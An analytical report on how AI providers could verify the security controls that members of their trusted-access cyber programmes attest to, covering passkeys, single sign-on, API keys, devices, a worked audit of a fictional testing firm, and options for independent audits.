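The calculation assumes that a check never fails an applicant that has the control. If the direct test wrongly failed 5 per cent of the 80 applicants that have the control, four would fail along with about 13 that had made false claims. Nearly a quarter of the failures would be mistakes, so a failed test is worth repeating before acting on the result.

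Using two checks doesn't always help as much as the percentages suggest, because both may rely on the same incomplete inventory.

### Four ways to check a claim

*Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) sets out how to assess the requirements that US defence contractors must meet. Published as NIST SP 800-171A, it is the companion to the standard that contractors score themselves against. It defines three methods. Examining means reviewing or inspecting something, such as a policy, a log or a configuration setting. Interviewing means discussing it with the people involved. Testing means operating it under specified conditions and comparing the actual result with the expected one.

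To check Larkfield's device claim, an assessor could examine the company's inventory, ask a tester which computers they used last week, or try to log in from a laptop that isn't in the inventory. The inventory would support the false claim, but asking the right tester would quickly disprove it. Interviews are a good way to find people and machines that the paperwork leaves out.

Each method can vary in depth (how closely the assessor looks) and coverage (how much the assessor looks at). Reading one firewall rule line by line has depth but little coverage. Ross and Pillitteri do not require a set number of methods or items, so two assessments that follow their document can differ greatly in strength. Assessors should report what they did as well as which document they followed.

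Their procedures also split a requirement into small statements that an assessor can judge separately. For accounts with special powers, the assessor first checks whether the organisation has defined who may hold them, then whether only those people do and whether they use ordinary accounts for ordinary work. An assessor could split Anthropic's undefined "background checks" in the same way, starting by writing down a definition, because without one almost any record could pass.

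A fourth method is for the provider to enforce the control in its own systems. An enforced rule can apply to every member all the time, whereas an assessor visits once and often looks at a sample. Enforcement costs little for each extra member, but it works only for controls that the provider's systems can detect.

### What Anthropic's Console enforces

The best-documented case of enforcement is the Claude Console, which keeps a workspace inactive until it meets the requirements. The administrator can open the Qualifications panel to see which requirement is unmet and how to meet it.

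Two requirements in the published instructions, the rule on API keys and the seat limit in the upper tiers, depend on how the member has set up its account. Under the same instructions, the administrator cannot turn the programme on in the default workspace and must choose another. Anthropic can also see email domains, though it does not say that the Console blocks a workspace containing an outside address.

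For the other controls, a reviewer can find out what the Console checks by asking the administrator to create an empty workspace, assign the programme to it and open the panel. The panel should list any requirement the new workspace doesn't meet. The administrator could then allow API keys in this workspace and confirm that it stays inactive. The test adds little risk because the workspace needs no members except the administrator, who already has a seat.

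Unless the panel turns out to list more, attestation is the only evidence for the controls on devices, malware protection, outbound networks and background checks. It is less certain whether this is also true of the login method and single sign-on, because a provider can observe part of each. These conclusions apply only to the Console. For an Enterprise plan, Anthropic describes assigning the programme to a role but mentions no equivalent status check, and for linked cloud accounts it describes only turning the tier on.

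### Claims, evidence and tests

This table covers every control that any of the three tiers requires. The "weakest acceptable evidence" is the least that would justify recording a claim as validated. The column on what Anthropic can see describes what Anthropic could observe from its own systems, whether or not it does.

| Control | Claim | Weakest acceptable evidence | Best test | What Anthropic can see unaided | How a false pass arises |
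|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Phishing-resistant login** | Every user logs in with a passkey, hardware key or equivalent | Current login policy for all users, with no weaker method allowed | Try to log in without the passkey, including through account recovery | Method used for direct logins; much less behind single sign-on | A password and phone code still work as a fallback |
| **API key expiry or removal** | No key is older than seven days, or there are no keys | Dated list of keys from every account and workspace | Send a request with a key that should have stopped working | Keys it issued | The list omits another account |
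| **Company-domain accounts** | Every user's account is on the company's domain | User list matched to current staff | Contact a sample of users through the staff directory | Email domains | Several people share one mailbox |
| **Single sign-on** | Users can log in only through the company's identity provider | Setting that makes it compulsory | Disable a trial user centrally and see whether access ends | Whether a login came that way | Single sign-on is available but optional |
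| **Organisation-controlled devices** | Users reach the model only from the organisation's computers | Inventory matched to computers in login records | Log in with valid credentials from an unlisted computer | Network address and type of browser or program | The inventory omits personal laptops |
| **Managed devices** | Central software administers those computers | Report showing each user's computer and its last contact | Change a harmless setting centrally and check the computer | Nothing direct | A computer joined once and no longer reports |
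| **Malware protection** | It runs on every managed device | Central report showing it on and up to date | Save a harmless test file and wait for the alert | Nothing direct | Users have excluded the folders they work in |
| **Outbound network controls** | Computers can send data only where the rules allow | Current rules, with all exceptions | Try to reach an unapproved server from the office and from home | Only the traffic that reaches Anthropic | The rules apply only in the office |
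| **Background checks** | The organisation has screened its staff | Dated confirmation for each user | Confirm a sample directly with the screening company | Nothing | The firm ordered a check that nobody completed |

The third column never lists a policy document alone, because a policy only shows what the organisation wants to happen. Larkfield could have an excellent policy against personal laptops and its staff could still use them.

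### Phishing-resistant login

A draft of NIST's login guidance, quoted by the FIDO Alliance (the industry group behind passkeys), defined phishing resistance as protection that works "without reliance on the vigilance of the subscriber". To test this, an assessor with Larkfield's written permission can set up a copy of its login page at another address and have a tester who knows about the exercise try to log in there. A passkey should not work on the copy, however convincing it looks.

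The assessor should then click "try another way" on the login page to see which other methods the account accepts. A thief can choose the weakest one, so a passkey adds little if the account also accepts a password and a texted code. The assessor should also test account recovery, because a thief who persuades the help desk to reset a login may be able to register their own passkey. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes a setting that closes these routes by turning off password login and recovery by email or text message. With this setting on, even OpenAI's support staff can't help a user regain a lost account.

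OpenAI cannot apply that setting to every organisation in its programme. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, it isn't available for enterprise-managed accounts or accounts on a claimed domain. This may be why OpenAI lets organisations attest to phishing-resistant single sign-on instead. To check such an attestation, a reviewer has to look for evidence at the organisation's identity provider.

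#### How a hardware passkey proves its type

W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the web standard for passkeys, allows software on an ordinary computer to create and hold them without a separate piece of hardware. Some passkeys also sync between devices. Syncing copies the private key, the secret part that proves the user's identity, according to NIST's 2024 guidance, quoted in Biometric Update's *NIST issues guidance to fit passkeys into digital identity recommendations*. NIST replaced that guidance in August 2025 with a new edition of its main login standard.

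A synced passkey still resists a fake login page, and it probably meets Anthropic's requirement, which is worded "phishing-resistant" and doesn't mention hardware. But someone who breaks into the cloud account that syncs the passkey may be able to copy it to their own computer. OpenAI's hardware rule for individual members addresses this risk because, as the FIDO Alliance explains, a passkey in a physical key cannot be copied remotely. Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* makes the wider claim that organisations can no longer rely on software-based controls, but Yubico sells such keys, so that claim warrants some caution.

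A site can learn what kind of device holds a passkey through attestation, which here means a cryptographic statement from the device and has nothing to do with an applicant's self-attestation. It happens when the user registers the passkey:

1. The site sends a random number, called a challenge, and asks for attestation.
2. The hardware key creates a new pair of cryptographic keys for that site. It keeps the private one and returns the public one.
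3. It also returns a statement of its model, signed with a key that the manufacturer installed, and the manufacturer's certificate.
4. The site verifies the signature and traces the certificate back to a manufacturer it trusts.
5. It compares the model number in the response with the one in the certificate, then looks up whether it accepts that model.

The Art of Service's *FIDO2 / WebAuthn*, a compliance reference, lists these verification steps and several types of attestation. In "self" attestation, the new passkey signs its own statement, so the signature is not evidence of who made the device. A site that accepts this type can record that it received attestation without learning whether the passkey is stored in hardware.

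The response also contains two markers, one showing whether the passkey can be backed up or synced and the other showing whether it has been. PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* lists both among the additions to the latest standard. They help catch honest mistakes, such as a tester registering a phone's synced passkey instead of the hardware key. Without attestation, though, a dishonest user could run software that reports false values.

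When the user logs in, the hardware key signs a fresh challenge with the private key it created at registration. The login doesn't normally include new proof of the key's model, so a reviewer who arrives months later needs the registration record to confirm it. If the site didn't request attestation at registration, the simplest remedy is to request it and have users register their keys again. The reviewer should also check every passkey on the account, because a user may have registered a hardware key for the audit and kept a synced one for daily use.

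#### What single sign-on tells the provider

With single sign-on, Anthropic sends the tester to Larkfield's identity provider, which handles the login and returns a signed message called an assertion. Anthropic doesn't see the login itself, but it can verify that Larkfield's identity provider issued the assertion for a named user, that the assertion is meant for Anthropic, and that it hasn't expired.

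The assertion may also describe how the user logged in. The common standards have fields for this, with values that can mean a password, a one-time code or a hardware-protected key. But an identity provider can leave this out or send a general value. Even a specific value comes from the customer's own system, so an administrator who misconfigures that system can unknowingly send Anthropic a false one.

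Timing can also mislead testers. A tester might log in to the identity provider with a passkey at 9 a.m. and open Claude at 3 p.m. The provider may issue a new assertion without asking for the passkey again, so a thief who took over the tester's browser session at noon could get into Claude.

The identity provider has the better evidence. The assessor can examine the login rule for the group that uses Claude, including any exceptions, and then read each approved user's login records. Emergency administrator accounts deserve attention because companies often exempt them from the rule. If members use Claude through another company's coding tool, such as Cursor, the assessor has to test that tool's login as well. Cursor takes on none of the obligations in Anthropic's programme, so the member has to supply this evidence itself.

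### API keys and short-lived credentials

The rule on API keys is the easiest control for a provider to check, because the provider issues the keys and can refuse them. In a Red Team workspace, an assessor can examine the Console setting and confirm it by sending one request with a key. The request should fail. The assessor then needs a list of keys from the organisation's other workspaces, because the attestation may cover those too.

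Workload identity federation, in which a program exchanges a signed token from its home system for a short-lived access token, has its own settings to check. According to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, the program specifies a rule, and Anthropic checks the signed token against only that rule. The program repeats the exchange before its access token expires.

An access token lasts for an hour by default, and the customer can choose anything from one minute to 24 hours. The token's life is also capped at twice the time left on the home system's token, but is always at least one minute. If the home token expires in ten minutes, the access token lasts at most 20 minutes, even if it is set to last an hour. A thief who copies a one-hour token at a random moment can use it for about 30 minutes on average, compared with three and a half days for a seven-day key.

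If a developer sets up federation but forgets to delete the old API key, the program keeps using the key, because Anthropic's software checks for an API key before it checks the federation settings. Nothing visibly breaks, so federation can appear to work. The command `ant auth status`, run where the program runs, shows which credential it is using. A Defense member preparing for 15 December should run the command, remove the key, run the command again and then delete the key in the Console.

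A rule can also be too broad. A customer can write one that accepts any program whose name begins in a certain way, which may let in programs the customer never considered. The assessor can test this by requesting access from a program that shouldn't qualify. OpenAI has a similar system, and its *Federation rules* explains that many outside identities can share one OpenAI account through a single rule. An investigator then couldn't tell from the account name alone which program made a request.

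By default, Anthropic accepts a home token only once if it carries a unique identifier, which stops a thief from reusing a copy. A customer whose system can't produce new tokens fast enough can turn this protection off, but this removes it for every rule that relies on the same identity system. An assessor should ask whether anyone has turned it off and why. They should also check whether any service accounts still have static keys, since a service account can use either a key or a federated token.

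### Devices and malware protection

A company can make login depend on the computer as well as the user by giving each of its machines a device certificate:

1. The company's management software tells the laptop to create a private key in its security chip, which is designed never to release it.
2. The company issues a certificate that links the matching public key to that laptop.
3. When a tester logs in, the identity provider asks for the certificate and sends a challenge, which the laptop signs with the private key.
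4. The identity provider verifies the signature and checks that the certificate is still valid. It may also ask the management software whether the laptop has its updates and disk encryption.
5. If everything passes, the identity provider sends Anthropic the usual assertion.

The best way to test whether a company allows access only from its own computers is to try logging in from a personal laptop with a tester's real passkey. The user and passkey are both valid, so only the device rule can block the login. If the login succeeds, the company doesn't technically enforce the restriction, even if its policy requires it.

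Some companies issue certificates but store the private keys in ordinary files, which a user or an intruder can copy to another machine. The assessor can check this by trying to export the key from a company laptop. A certificate can also keep working after the company stops managing the laptop, if nobody cancels it. A check at login may not protect the rest of the session, because a thief might move the session to another computer.

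A provider could ask members to route all programme traffic through network addresses registered in advance, and refuse requests from elsewhere. This would partly substitute for seeing the devices. It would stop many uses of a stolen login, but requests from a personal laptop on Larkfield's own network would still get through.

Malware protection, which Anthropic requires only for Specialized Access, can interfere with a penetration tester's work because it looks for the attack tools that testers use. A tester may therefore exclude a large folder from scanning or turn the protection off during a job. The central report may still show it as installed. An assessor can place a standard harmless test file in the folder where the tester keeps their tools and see whether anyone receives an alert.

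### Outbound network controls

This control is also harder to run for penetration testers, because they connect to many unfamiliar systems. A strict allowlist has to change with each job, and a company may give its testers a broad exception to avoid updating it. An assessor should look for exceptions that cover the people with access to the model.

To test the control, the assessor sets up a harmless server that isn't on the allowlist and tries to send it a small file from a tester's computer. They should also try types of traffic other than ordinary web traffic, and repeat the test from home with the company's virtual private network (VPN) turned off. If the company uses only a denylist, the file will probably get through. The assessor then needs to know whether Anthropic accepts denylists, which is unclear from the help page. Programs that run the model on a cloud server need the same test,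 because they may be under different rules from the laptops.

Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes a feature that controls a small part of this traffic. The testing company's proxy, which relays staff's web traffic, adds a header to every request to Claude. Anthropic checks the header and refuses any account belonging to an organisation not on the allowed list. This stops a tester on the company network from sending client data to a personal Claude account.

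The feature doesn't restrict traffic to other sites, and it has no effect on someone who uses Larkfield's account from a network without the proxy. It is still some evidence for the wider claim, because requests to Claude are encrypted and a proxy must decrypt them to add a header. A company that can do this has at least part of what it needs to control outbound traffic.

### Background checks

Assessors can verify background checks without reading anyone's private history. They need to know who carried out each check, what it covered, when it finished, and whether the organisation had resolved any concern before granting access. A screening company can confirm these points for a sample of people.

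The sample should come from the list of people with access to the model. If the human resources department picks the names, it may pick employees with complete files and leave out contractors, even if nobody intends to deceive. A completed background check is limited evidence that someone is trustworthy, because it covers only what that person did before it, in the places where the screening company looked.

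### A test record for Larkfield

Suppose an independent assessor visits Larkfield on days 45 and 46, about three weeks after the firm first used Red Team Access. Larkfield uses single sign-on, although its tier doesn't require it, and its staff must use a VPN to reach Claude. The assessor records each finding in Ross and Pillitteri's terms, as "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". The second term can also mean that the assessor lacked enough information to decide, so the assessor also records the reason.

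| | |
|---|---|
| **Organisation and tier** | Larkfield Testing, Red Team Access |
| **Account** | One Claude Console workspace, for internal work only |
| **Wording tested** | Larkfield's downloaded copy of its application |
| **People covered** | 12 testers and one administrator |
| **Records examined** | All logins from day 21 to day 44 |
| **"Organisation-controlled" taken to mean** | Larkfield owns the computer and lists it in its inventory |

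| Control | What the assessor did | Result | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Phishing-resistant login** | Examined the login rule and all 13 users' login methods; tried a password, a phone code and account recovery on two accounts | All 13 use hardware passkeys; every attempt to avoid them failed | Satisfied |
| **API keys** | Examined the Qualifications panel and all other workspaces; sent one request with a key | Programme workspace refused the key; one key elsewhere was three days old, with records of weekly replacement | Satisfied |
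| **Company-domain accounts** | Matched all 13 accounts to the payroll; spoke to each user | One current employee per account | Satisfied |
| **Organisation-controlled devices** | Compared logins with the inventory; interviewed all 13 users; tried a login from a personal laptop | Logins came from 13 computers, of which the inventory listed 10; three testers confirmed using their own; the trial login succeeded | **Other than satisfied:** control missing for three users |
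| **Outbound network controls** | Tried to reach an unapproved server from four computers, including one personal laptop, in the office and from home | Every attempt failed; the Claude session ended when the VPN disconnected | Satisfied |
| **Background checks** | Examined completion dates for all 13; confirmed five, picked at random, with the screening company | All finished before access began | Satisfied |

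| | |
|---|---|
| **Overall result** | Five of six controls validated; Red Team Access not validated |
| **When the fault began** | Before the attestation, according to the three testers |
| **What the attestation left out** | Computers that Larkfield had not bought |
| **When the administrator learned of it** | Day 45, from the assessor |
| **Not tested** | Malware protection and central device management, which this tier does not list |

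The personal laptops passed the outbound test because their traffic went through Larkfield's VPN, which blocked the unapproved server for every computer connected to it. If staff could reach Claude without the VPN, the same three laptops would probably have caused two controls to fail.

Larkfield could correct the fault by buying three laptops and blocking logins from any other computer. It would then pass under the assessor's reading of "organisation-controlled", even without management software on the laptops. Someone who read the phrase more strictly would need to retest all 13 computers, and could see why from the record.

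## Using independent audits and existing certificates

The assessor needed two days to check Larkfield, and a provider would struggle to arrange such a visit for every member. But many organisations already pay an outside auditor to examine their security. When an in-house red team applies for Red Team Access, Anthropic accepts an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 Type II report as audit evidence that the team's company has a security programme. Either document could also spare a reviewer some testing, but only if the auditor looked at the people, computers and accounts that will use the model.

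### What each document establishes

An organisation seeking ISO/IEC 27001 certification first decides which part of its business the certificate will cover. It assesses the risks in that part, chooses controls to deal with them, and compares its choices with the standard's list of 93 controls. It can leave out a listed control if it gives a reason. It records its choices and reasons in a document called the Statement of Applicability.

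A certification body then reviews the paperwork and visits to see whether the organisation does what it has written down. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter visit at least once a year. The organisation must fix any serious fault before it gets the certificate, but for a minor one it usually needs only an accepted plan to fix it. The certificate doesn't list faults, so a reviewer has to ask the organisation for the audit report.

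An independent accounting firm writes a SOC 2 report using criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company's managers describe a system and list the controls they believe meet the criteria. In a Type I report, the auditor assesses the design of those controls on a single date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and describes each test and its result.

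If a control fails a test, the auditor lists an exception. For example, two of 25 departing employees might have kept their logins for a week. The auditor can still give a favourable opinion if the controls as a whole met the criteria. A reviewer who reads only the opinion could therefore miss an exception in a control that the applicant has attested to.

Under both schemes the organisation chooses its own controls, within limits. A company that considers ordinary MFA strong enough for its risks may well get a certificate or a clean report and still not meet Anthropic's requirement for phishing-resistant login.

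### Checking whether a report covers the model's users

A reviewer can check the scope in this order:

1. Confirm with the certification body or accounting firm that the document is genuine, and compare the legal name on it with the name on the application.
2. Get the current list of approved users from the provider's settings, and the list of computers they use from login records. Doing this before reading the auditor's report keeps the company's description of itself from deciding whom the reviewer looks for.
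3. Look for those users in the report's system description, or in the certificate's scope and the Statement of Applicability.
4. Look for their computers, their accounts with the provider and the system that handles their logins. Check whether the report leaves out a supplier that runs any of these.
5. For each attested control, find the matching test and read the sample size, the result and any exceptions.
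6. Compare the dates. The report can't cover a person or account that arrived after its period ended.
7. Record which controls the auditor's tests cover, and test the others directly.

Suppose Larkfield has a SOC 2 Type II report on its client portal, the website where clients download their test results. The auditor gave a favourable opinion and found no exceptions.

| | Covered by the SOC 2 report | Used in Anthropic's programme |
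|---|---|---|
| **Organisation** | Larkfield Testing | Larkfield Testing |
| **People** | Six developers who run the portal | 12 testers and one administrator |
| **Computers** | Six company laptops | 13 computers, three of them personal |
| **Accounts** | The portal's cloud account | A Claude Console workspace |
| **Period** | January to June 2026 | From October 2026 |
| **Background checks** | Three people hired during the period | 13 people, one of them hired during the period |

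The report is accurate, and Larkfield's clients can rely on it when they use the portal. For Anthropic's purposes, it validates only one tester's background check. A hurried reviewer could easily see that the auditor tested company laptops and found no fault, and wrongly record Larkfield's device claim as validated.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this kind of mistake an abstraction error, which means judging a whole organisation from a partial view. They warn that auditors tend to examine what is easiest to see rather than what carries the most risk. A client portal is easy to audit because it is a single system with a clear boundary, while penetration testers' work is harder to audit because they carry laptops around and change their tools for every job.

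Larkfield might offer a bridge letter to cover the months since June, in which its managers state that nothing important has changed since the audit period ended. The letter is another self-attestation, and it can't extend the audit report to people the auditor never considered.

A better remedy is to have the auditor include the testers, their computers and the programme's accounts in next year's report. A provider could publish exact wording for each control, so that different auditors test the same thing.

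### RUSI's framework for outside access

General security audits rarely cover what an intruder could do with a frontier model. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, has published a framework that does. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project.

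The framework is for outside evaluators, the companies and independent researchers who test a developer's models for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. Evaluators sometimes need to see inside a model, so the framework sorts access into three levels, borrowed from earlier work by Charnock and colleagues. At AL1, evaluators can only send requests and read the answers. At AL2, they can see some internal data or retrain the model on their own examples. At AL3, they have access to everything, including the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the training data.

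The framework also names seven security risks, plus "weaponisation" as a possible outcome. Its Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each risk. The table below gives the ratings for sending requests and reading answers, the type of access closest to what programme members have. The last column is a judgement about members, whom the framework does not cover.

| Risk | Meaning | Rating | Relevance to programme members |
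|---|---|---|---|
| **Model theft** | Copying the model, for instance by training another one on its answers | Medium | Similar |
| **Capability reconstruction** | Learning enough about how the developer built the model to build one like it | Low | Similar |
| **Model manipulation** | Changing the model itself | Not applicable | None |
| **Jailbreak** | Getting around the safeguards | High | Lower in upper tiers, which have fewer safeguards to get around |
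| **Accidental exposure** | Leaking sensitive information by mistake | Low | Higher, because members hold lists of unrepaired flaws |
| **Credential compromise** | Using a stolen login or key | Medium | Higher |
| **Access persistence** | Using access that should have ended | Medium | Higher |
| **Weaponisation** | Using the model to cause real harm | Medium | Higher |

Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative and open to change. They rate a risk "high" when the access is a primary means of attack and the attack would be much harder without it. A stolen Red Team account fits that description, at least for an attacker who has no comparable model.

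The three access levels are of little use for trusted-access programmes because they measure how much of a model's inner workings a user can see. Defense and Red Team members would both be at AL1, although the model does far more offensive work for Red Team members.

The proposed controls are much more useful. The framework recommends hardware security keys, the minimum necessary permissions, and monitoring for unusual activity to protect against stolen credentials. It also recommends automatic expiry, a routine for removing access when people leave, and searches for dormant accounts, so that access doesn't outlast its purpose. All of these controls suit programme members with almost no adaptation.

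The framework illustrates credential theft with an August 2025 attack on Drift, a chatbot made by the software company Salesloft. Attackers stole the tokens that connected the chatbot to customers' Salesforce accounts and used them to copy large volumes of data. Programme members that connect Claude or GPT models to their own tools create similar tokens, and an audit of staff logins alone would miss them.

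The framework also calls for a mandatory "security posture" assessment of evaluators before they get access. This would be a demanding rule for a trusted-access programme, because many members currently get access based on an attestation. The framework doesn't specify what the assessment should include or who should carry it out.

### How much assurance an audit gives

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that show how far readers can trust an audit's conclusions. They describe their cost estimates as loose and very uncertain.

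| Level | Length | Basis for the conclusions | What the auditor can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | A few weeks | Tests of one AI system, but heavy reliance on the company's statements | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| **AAL-2** | Months | Direct evidence, including interviews and samples of records | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
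| **AAL-3** | Several years | Full access and continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| **AAL-4** | Continuous | Checks designed to catch a company that is actively deceiving the auditor | Unknown methods of evasion; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year. They did not yet consider the two higher levels feasible.

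These levels are for audits of AI developers, and the results matter to outsiders such as investors, insurers and governments. In a trusted-access programme, the developer relies on the audit and its customer undergoes it. The assessor therefore doesn't need to test models or account for computing power, and only has to examine the people, devices, accounts and suppliers that the customer's access depends on.

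The cost of each audit also has to fall. At the bottom of the AAL-1 price range, auditing OpenAI's 2,000 organisations and workspaces would cost $600 million. If an assessor instead spent three days on each, including writing the report, and charged $2,000 a day, the total would be $12 million, just over 1 per cent of the $1 billion OpenAI announced for defenders.

An audit that relied on company statements as much as AAL-1 does would add little, because the provider already has the member's statements. It would be more useful to borrow AAL-2's principle that auditors use documents to plan their work but base their conclusions on direct evidence. Larkfield's assessor did this in two days because there were only six controls and 13 people to check.

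Before the visit, the provider can also give the assessor its own list of users and any login records it keeps, which outsiders relying on a developer's audit usually can't do. The member is then less likely to leave somebody out, whether by accident or on purpose.

Reporting also has to change. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the audited company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, and give the public a summary. But a provider deciding whether to admit a member needs the detailed findings on every attested control, and should get them directly from the assessor because the member has a reason to edit them. The assessor should leave out the names of the member's clients and the flaws found in those clients' systems, since the provider doesn't need them.

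Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. A provider could state in its terms that an unexplained refusal counts as a failure to validate the control.

### Who pays the auditor

Companies normally choose and pay the firms that audit them for ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2. An auditor who fails a client may lose next year's fee, and a client can look for a more lenient firm. Brundage and colleagues warn that this can turn audits into "rubber stamping", and they say it happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

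They propose several safeguards. The audit fee should not depend on the result. Lead auditors should own no direct stake in the company they audit, and audit firms should keep consulting separate from auditing. People who move between an auditor and a company it audits should observe a cooling-off period. No single client should provide too much of an audit firm's income; the limit in other fields is 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees.

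These conditions would stop Larkfield from using a consultant who had helped to prepare the attestation. They would not solve a problem peculiar to this sector, where the people best qualified to test a penetration testing firm often work for its competitors. Some of those competitors will be in the same programme. Two firms that assessed each other would each have a reason to be lenient, so a provider should forbid reciprocal assessments.

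The usual arrangement is easier to defend when the auditor is a large, licensed accounting firm or certification body, because its reputation is worth more than one client's fee and it already answers to professional rules. The defence is weaker for a small security consultancy with three clients and no regulator. An employee of the audited company has even less independence. Boeing employees, for example, certified parts of the 737 MAX airliner on the US regulator's behalf. Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys in which 39 per cent of these employees felt undue pressure from management and 29 per cent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

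If the provider paid the assessor, the member would no longer have influence over the fee, but the provider has its own interest in the result. Anthropic and OpenAI earn money when members use their models, and they would lose customers if the assessor were strict. They also have strong reasons to keep attackers out, because a serious attack through a member's account would damage their reputation and might bring new regulation. However, the income from a member is immediate and fairly certain, while the harm may never happen, fall on strangers, or never be traced to the account.

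Brundage and colleagues mention payment by insurers, industry levies and funds run by a regulator as alternatives. They do not yet recommend any of these, because there is little evidence on how well they work. A levy would suit these programmes reasonably well. Every member would pay a fixed fee into a common fund, and a body that neither the member nor the provider controlled would choose the assessor. Small members might need a discount, since a flat fee of $6,000 is a much greater burden for a lone researcher than for a bank.

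### Who could run a shared assessment

A company that belongs to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes would benefit from one assessment that both providers accepted. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), from the US research organisation RAND, studies seven US security regimes and sets out four models for securing AI developers' own systems. The table adapts these models to programme members.

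| Model | How it could work for members | Best argument for | Best argument against |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Government-enforced standards** | A law sets the controls and an agency inspects members | An agency can demand evidence and punish false statements | It needs a new law, and the agency may lack inspectors |
| **Government authorisation** | An accredited assessor checks a member, the government approves it, and every provider accepts the approval | One approval replaces several | Slow approvals would delay defenders, and foreign members may not qualify |
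| **Industry consortium** | Providers agree on the controls and approve assessors | Providers can refuse access to anyone who won't take part | The companies that profit from admission set the standard |
| **Assisted self-regulation** | Members assess themselves, with government help such as penetration testing and staff vetting | It is quick and cheap, and helps small members improve | Members with false claims may never ask for help |

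RAND's case studies show how short of staff an enforcing agency can be. The US health privacy law, HIPAA, covers more than a million organisations, yet the office that enforces it at one point had only 60 investigators. Its investigative staff fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, while reported breaches rose sharply. The government relied on self-assessment in HIPAA's early years, then audited a sample of organisations and found widespread failures to comply.

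Government authorisation can also be so slow that people bypass it. When the federal programme for approving cloud services fell behind, some agencies used services it had not approved. A defender waiting months for approval might turn to a less restricted model elsewhere.

The payment card industry is the closest example of an industry consortium. It sets security rules for every business that handles card data, but researchers found that some of its approved scanning tools missed known vulnerabilities, so businesses with serious weaknesses sometimes passed. An AI consortium could guard against this by sending each assessor to a practice company with a planted fault, such as three personal laptops missing from the inventory, and approving only the assessors who find it.

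Mitch and colleagues rate the likelihood of compliance under a consortium as medium-low, because no developer would have to join. This drawback is much smaller for programme members, since the consortium's own companies control the access that members want and can make an assessment a condition of it. The US electricity industry body had no such leverage when its grid standards were voluntary, and some companies did not fully follow them until Congress gave it enforcement powers in 2005.

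A consortium therefore seems the most practical of the four for an ordinary Defense or Red Team member, provided that people outside the providers have a real say in the standard. It also doesn't depend on government support for outside assessments, which is in doubt since the Pentagon suspended its own scheme. The case for government involvement is stronger in the Specialized tier, where Anthropic already reviews applicants with the US government and where misuse could disrupt power or payments. A consortium can't compel a member it has expelled to hand over evidence.

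### FedRAMP 20x and automated evidence

An assessment report starts to go out of date as soon as the assessor leaves, whoever runs the assessment. The US government is trying to reduce this problem in its Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which approves cloud services for use by federal agencies. Under the older process, a company wrote long descriptions of its controls, an outside assessor checked them, and the company updated the paperwork at intervals.

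FedRAMP 20x, a faster version of the process, moves from descriptions of security to measurements of it. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports that products now have to demonstrate their security through "Key Security Indicators", which measure outcomes. The aim is for a company's systems to produce much of this evidence automatically, so that the company can repeat a check whenever something changes. An outside assessor can then spend more time judging whether the measurements are sound.

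The new process has four classes. Class A is a new entry level, and B, C and D correspond roughly to the old low, moderate and high levels. On 3 November 2026 Will reported the following progress:

| Class | Full certifications | Pilot certifications |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 7 | None reported |
| **B** | 0 | 12 |
| **C** | 1 (Perplexity, an AI search company) | About 14, including OpenAI's ChatGPT |
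| **D** | 0 | None reported |

Nearly 100 more products had started the process, including some from Anthropic. The first Class A certification came over 17 months after the announcement of 20x, and FedRAMP hopes eventually to certify thousands of services. The results so far show that companies can get through the new process, but not whether it finds more faults than the old one did.

These certifications cover the providers' products, not the customers who use them. A pass for Anthropic's product would not show whether Larkfield's laptops are secure. The method could still work for programme members, because several of their controls produce records that software can count.

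Larkfield claimed in writing that its staff use only the organisation's computers. A daily indicator could instead report how many computers had logged in to Claude and how many of those were in the inventory. On the day the assessor arrived, it would have shown that 10 of the 13 computers were in the inventory.

The indicator has to be calculated from the logins, because one calculated from Larkfield's inventory would be 10 out of 10 every day. Someone independent also has to confirm that the software counts every login, including those that reach the model through a cloud account or another company's coding tool.

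## Choosing whom to audit and acting on the result

An indicator like this could run at every member, but a person still has to visit some members to confirm that the software counts correctly and to check controls that leave no useful log. A provider is unlikely to visit every member each year, so it has to choose which ones to visit.

Suppose a programme has 2,000 organisations in three tiers and can pay for 200 audits a year. If each audit is a three-day assessment costing $6,000, the total is $1.2 million a year and the work occupies about three full-time assessors.

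| Tier | Organisations | Audits a year | Share audited | How the provider chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 50 | 50 | 100% | Everyone |
| **Middle** | 250 | 90 | 36% | 50 by risk, then 40 at random from the other 200 |
| **Base** | 1,700 | 60 | 3.5% | At random |

The provider audits every member of the top tier because the tier is small and a false claim there could do the most harm. A base-tier member can expect an audit about once every 28 years.

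### Why some choices have to be random

Choosing members to audit by risk usually finds more faults per visit. In the middle tier, the provider might pick those with the most users, the fastest growth or the least evidence. But the provider can only rank members by the dangers it already knows. Larkfield has just 13 users and a respected accreditation, so it would probably rank near the bottom, and the provider would not check its laptops.

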